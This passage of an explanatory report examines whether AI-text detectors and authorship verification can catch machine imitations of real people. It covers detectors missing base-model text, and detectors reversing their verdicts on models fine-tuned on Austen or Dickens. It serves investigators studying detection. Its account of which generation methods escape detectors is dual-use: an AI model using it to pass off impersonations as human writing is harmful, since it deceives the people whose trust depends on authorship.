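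*Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) reports that Pangram 4, a newer version of the detector, also generally fails to flag text by base models from several families. The paper notes that Pangram's own technical report places such text outside the detector's scope.

These detectors therefore mainly recognize the style that post-training produces. This fits the view that post-training selects one character from the many a base model can simulate. Base-model text may still be distinguishable from human text, because a detector can miss a trace it never learned to recognize. Kang and colleagues found that base models' comments were less predictable than people's, a difference that another detector might use.

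The other case where detectors fail is when a model is trained further on one author, as with the models fine-tuned on novelists. To avoid false alarms, Chakrabarty and colleagues counted an excerpt as machine text only if it scored above 0.9 out of 1. A lower threshold might have caught a few more.

In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for three base models on each of seven authors, including Austen, Dickens and Plato, and had the models continue the first 30 tokens of real passages. They then tested seven detectors that use statistics such as how predictable the text is. The detectors' average AUC was 0.49 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.41 for Phi-4 and 0.32 for Qwen3 4B, compared with 0.68 to 0.87 for ordinary machine text from four older models.

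An AUC far below 0.5 means a detector gets the answer backward. One of the seven, Fast-DetectGPT, scored 0.09 on Qwen's imitations, so in 91% of comparisons it rated the real passage as more machine-like than the imitation. These detectors treat predictable text as a sign of a machine. Austen and Dickens are probably in most models' training data, which would make their real prose unusually predictable. Gao and colleagues describe this general pattern as a reversal in which features that usually indicate a machine indicate a human instead.

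The imitations could still be distinguished from the originals. Anyone who knew that a passage was either by Dickens or by a model trained on Dickens could reverse Fast-DetectGPT's classification, but an investigator with an anonymous text would not know whether to reverse it. Newer commercial detectors may not make this mistake, but they need testing on current models fine-tuned on living authors, whose prose is less widely copied than Austen's.

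### Checking the claimed author

A detector's finding that a text is machine-generated is weak evidence of impersonation when the claimed author might have used a chatbot. For example, a Pangram flag on one of the signed peer reviews in Desai and colleagues' collection suggests that the reviewer had help from a chatbot, not that someone else submitted the review.

Authorship verification addresses the third question directly, but some of the forensic systems that rejected GPT-4o's imitations probably did so partly because the text showed signs of machine writing. Text from a base model, or from a model fine-tuned on the author's writing, may lack those signs. A verification system would then have to rely on the author's habits alone, and success against prompted chat models does not show how well it would do.

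A chat model asked who wrote a text can mistake an imitation for the work of the person imitated. Opus 5.5 attributed some of its own imitations to the Reddit users it was imitating, but it had been asked for a username, which implied a human author. An investigator should first ask whether a machine wrote the text, and should treat a match with the claimed person only as evidence of similar style, which a good imitation would also have.

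### When imitations are rare

How reliable a flag is also depends on how common imitations are. Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are machine-written imitations and the rest were written by the people who signed them. A detector that catches 97% of the imitations and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine messages will flag 97 imitations and 99 genuine messages, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong.

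In general, if a share r of the messages are imitations, and the detector catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the probability that a flagged message is an imitation is:

P(imitation | flag) = s × r ÷ [s × r + f × (1 − r)]

The next table applies the formula with s at 97%.

| False-alarm rate | 1 message in 100 is an imitation | 1 message in 1,000 is an imitation |
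|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 66% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 91% |

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that users of a detector decide what false-alarm rate they can accept, then set its threshold to match. They treat 0.5% as a strict limit, and of the four detectors they tested, only Pangram could meet it and still catch machine text reliably. But when 1 message in 100 is an imitation, a third of the flags at a 0.5% false-alarm rate would be false. The false-alarm rates of about 0.01% in the newest tests reduce that share much more than the drop from 1% to 0.5% does.

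Even with a low false-alarm rate, a detector that misses most imitations gives little added reason to trust an unflagged message. If 100 of 10,000 messages were imitations written by a base model, and the detector caught 9.2% of them, as Pangram did in Anand and colleagues' test, about 91 would go unflagged. The probability that an unflagged message is an imitation would then fall only from 1% to 0.91%. If the imitations were ordinary chatbot text and the detector caught 97% of them, it would fall to 0.03%.

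Verification by style is even less suited to screening large numbers of messages. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are imitations. At the error rate of Gupta and Ishihara's threshold, about one in ten, a system would reject about 990 of the 9,900 genuine messages. Even if it caught every imitation, only 9% of its rejections would be correct. Verification is more useful for a single disputed letter that an investigator has other reasons to doubt. If those reasons put the probability of forgery at 50%, and the system rejects nine in ten forgeries and one in ten genuine letters, a rejection raises that probability to 90%.
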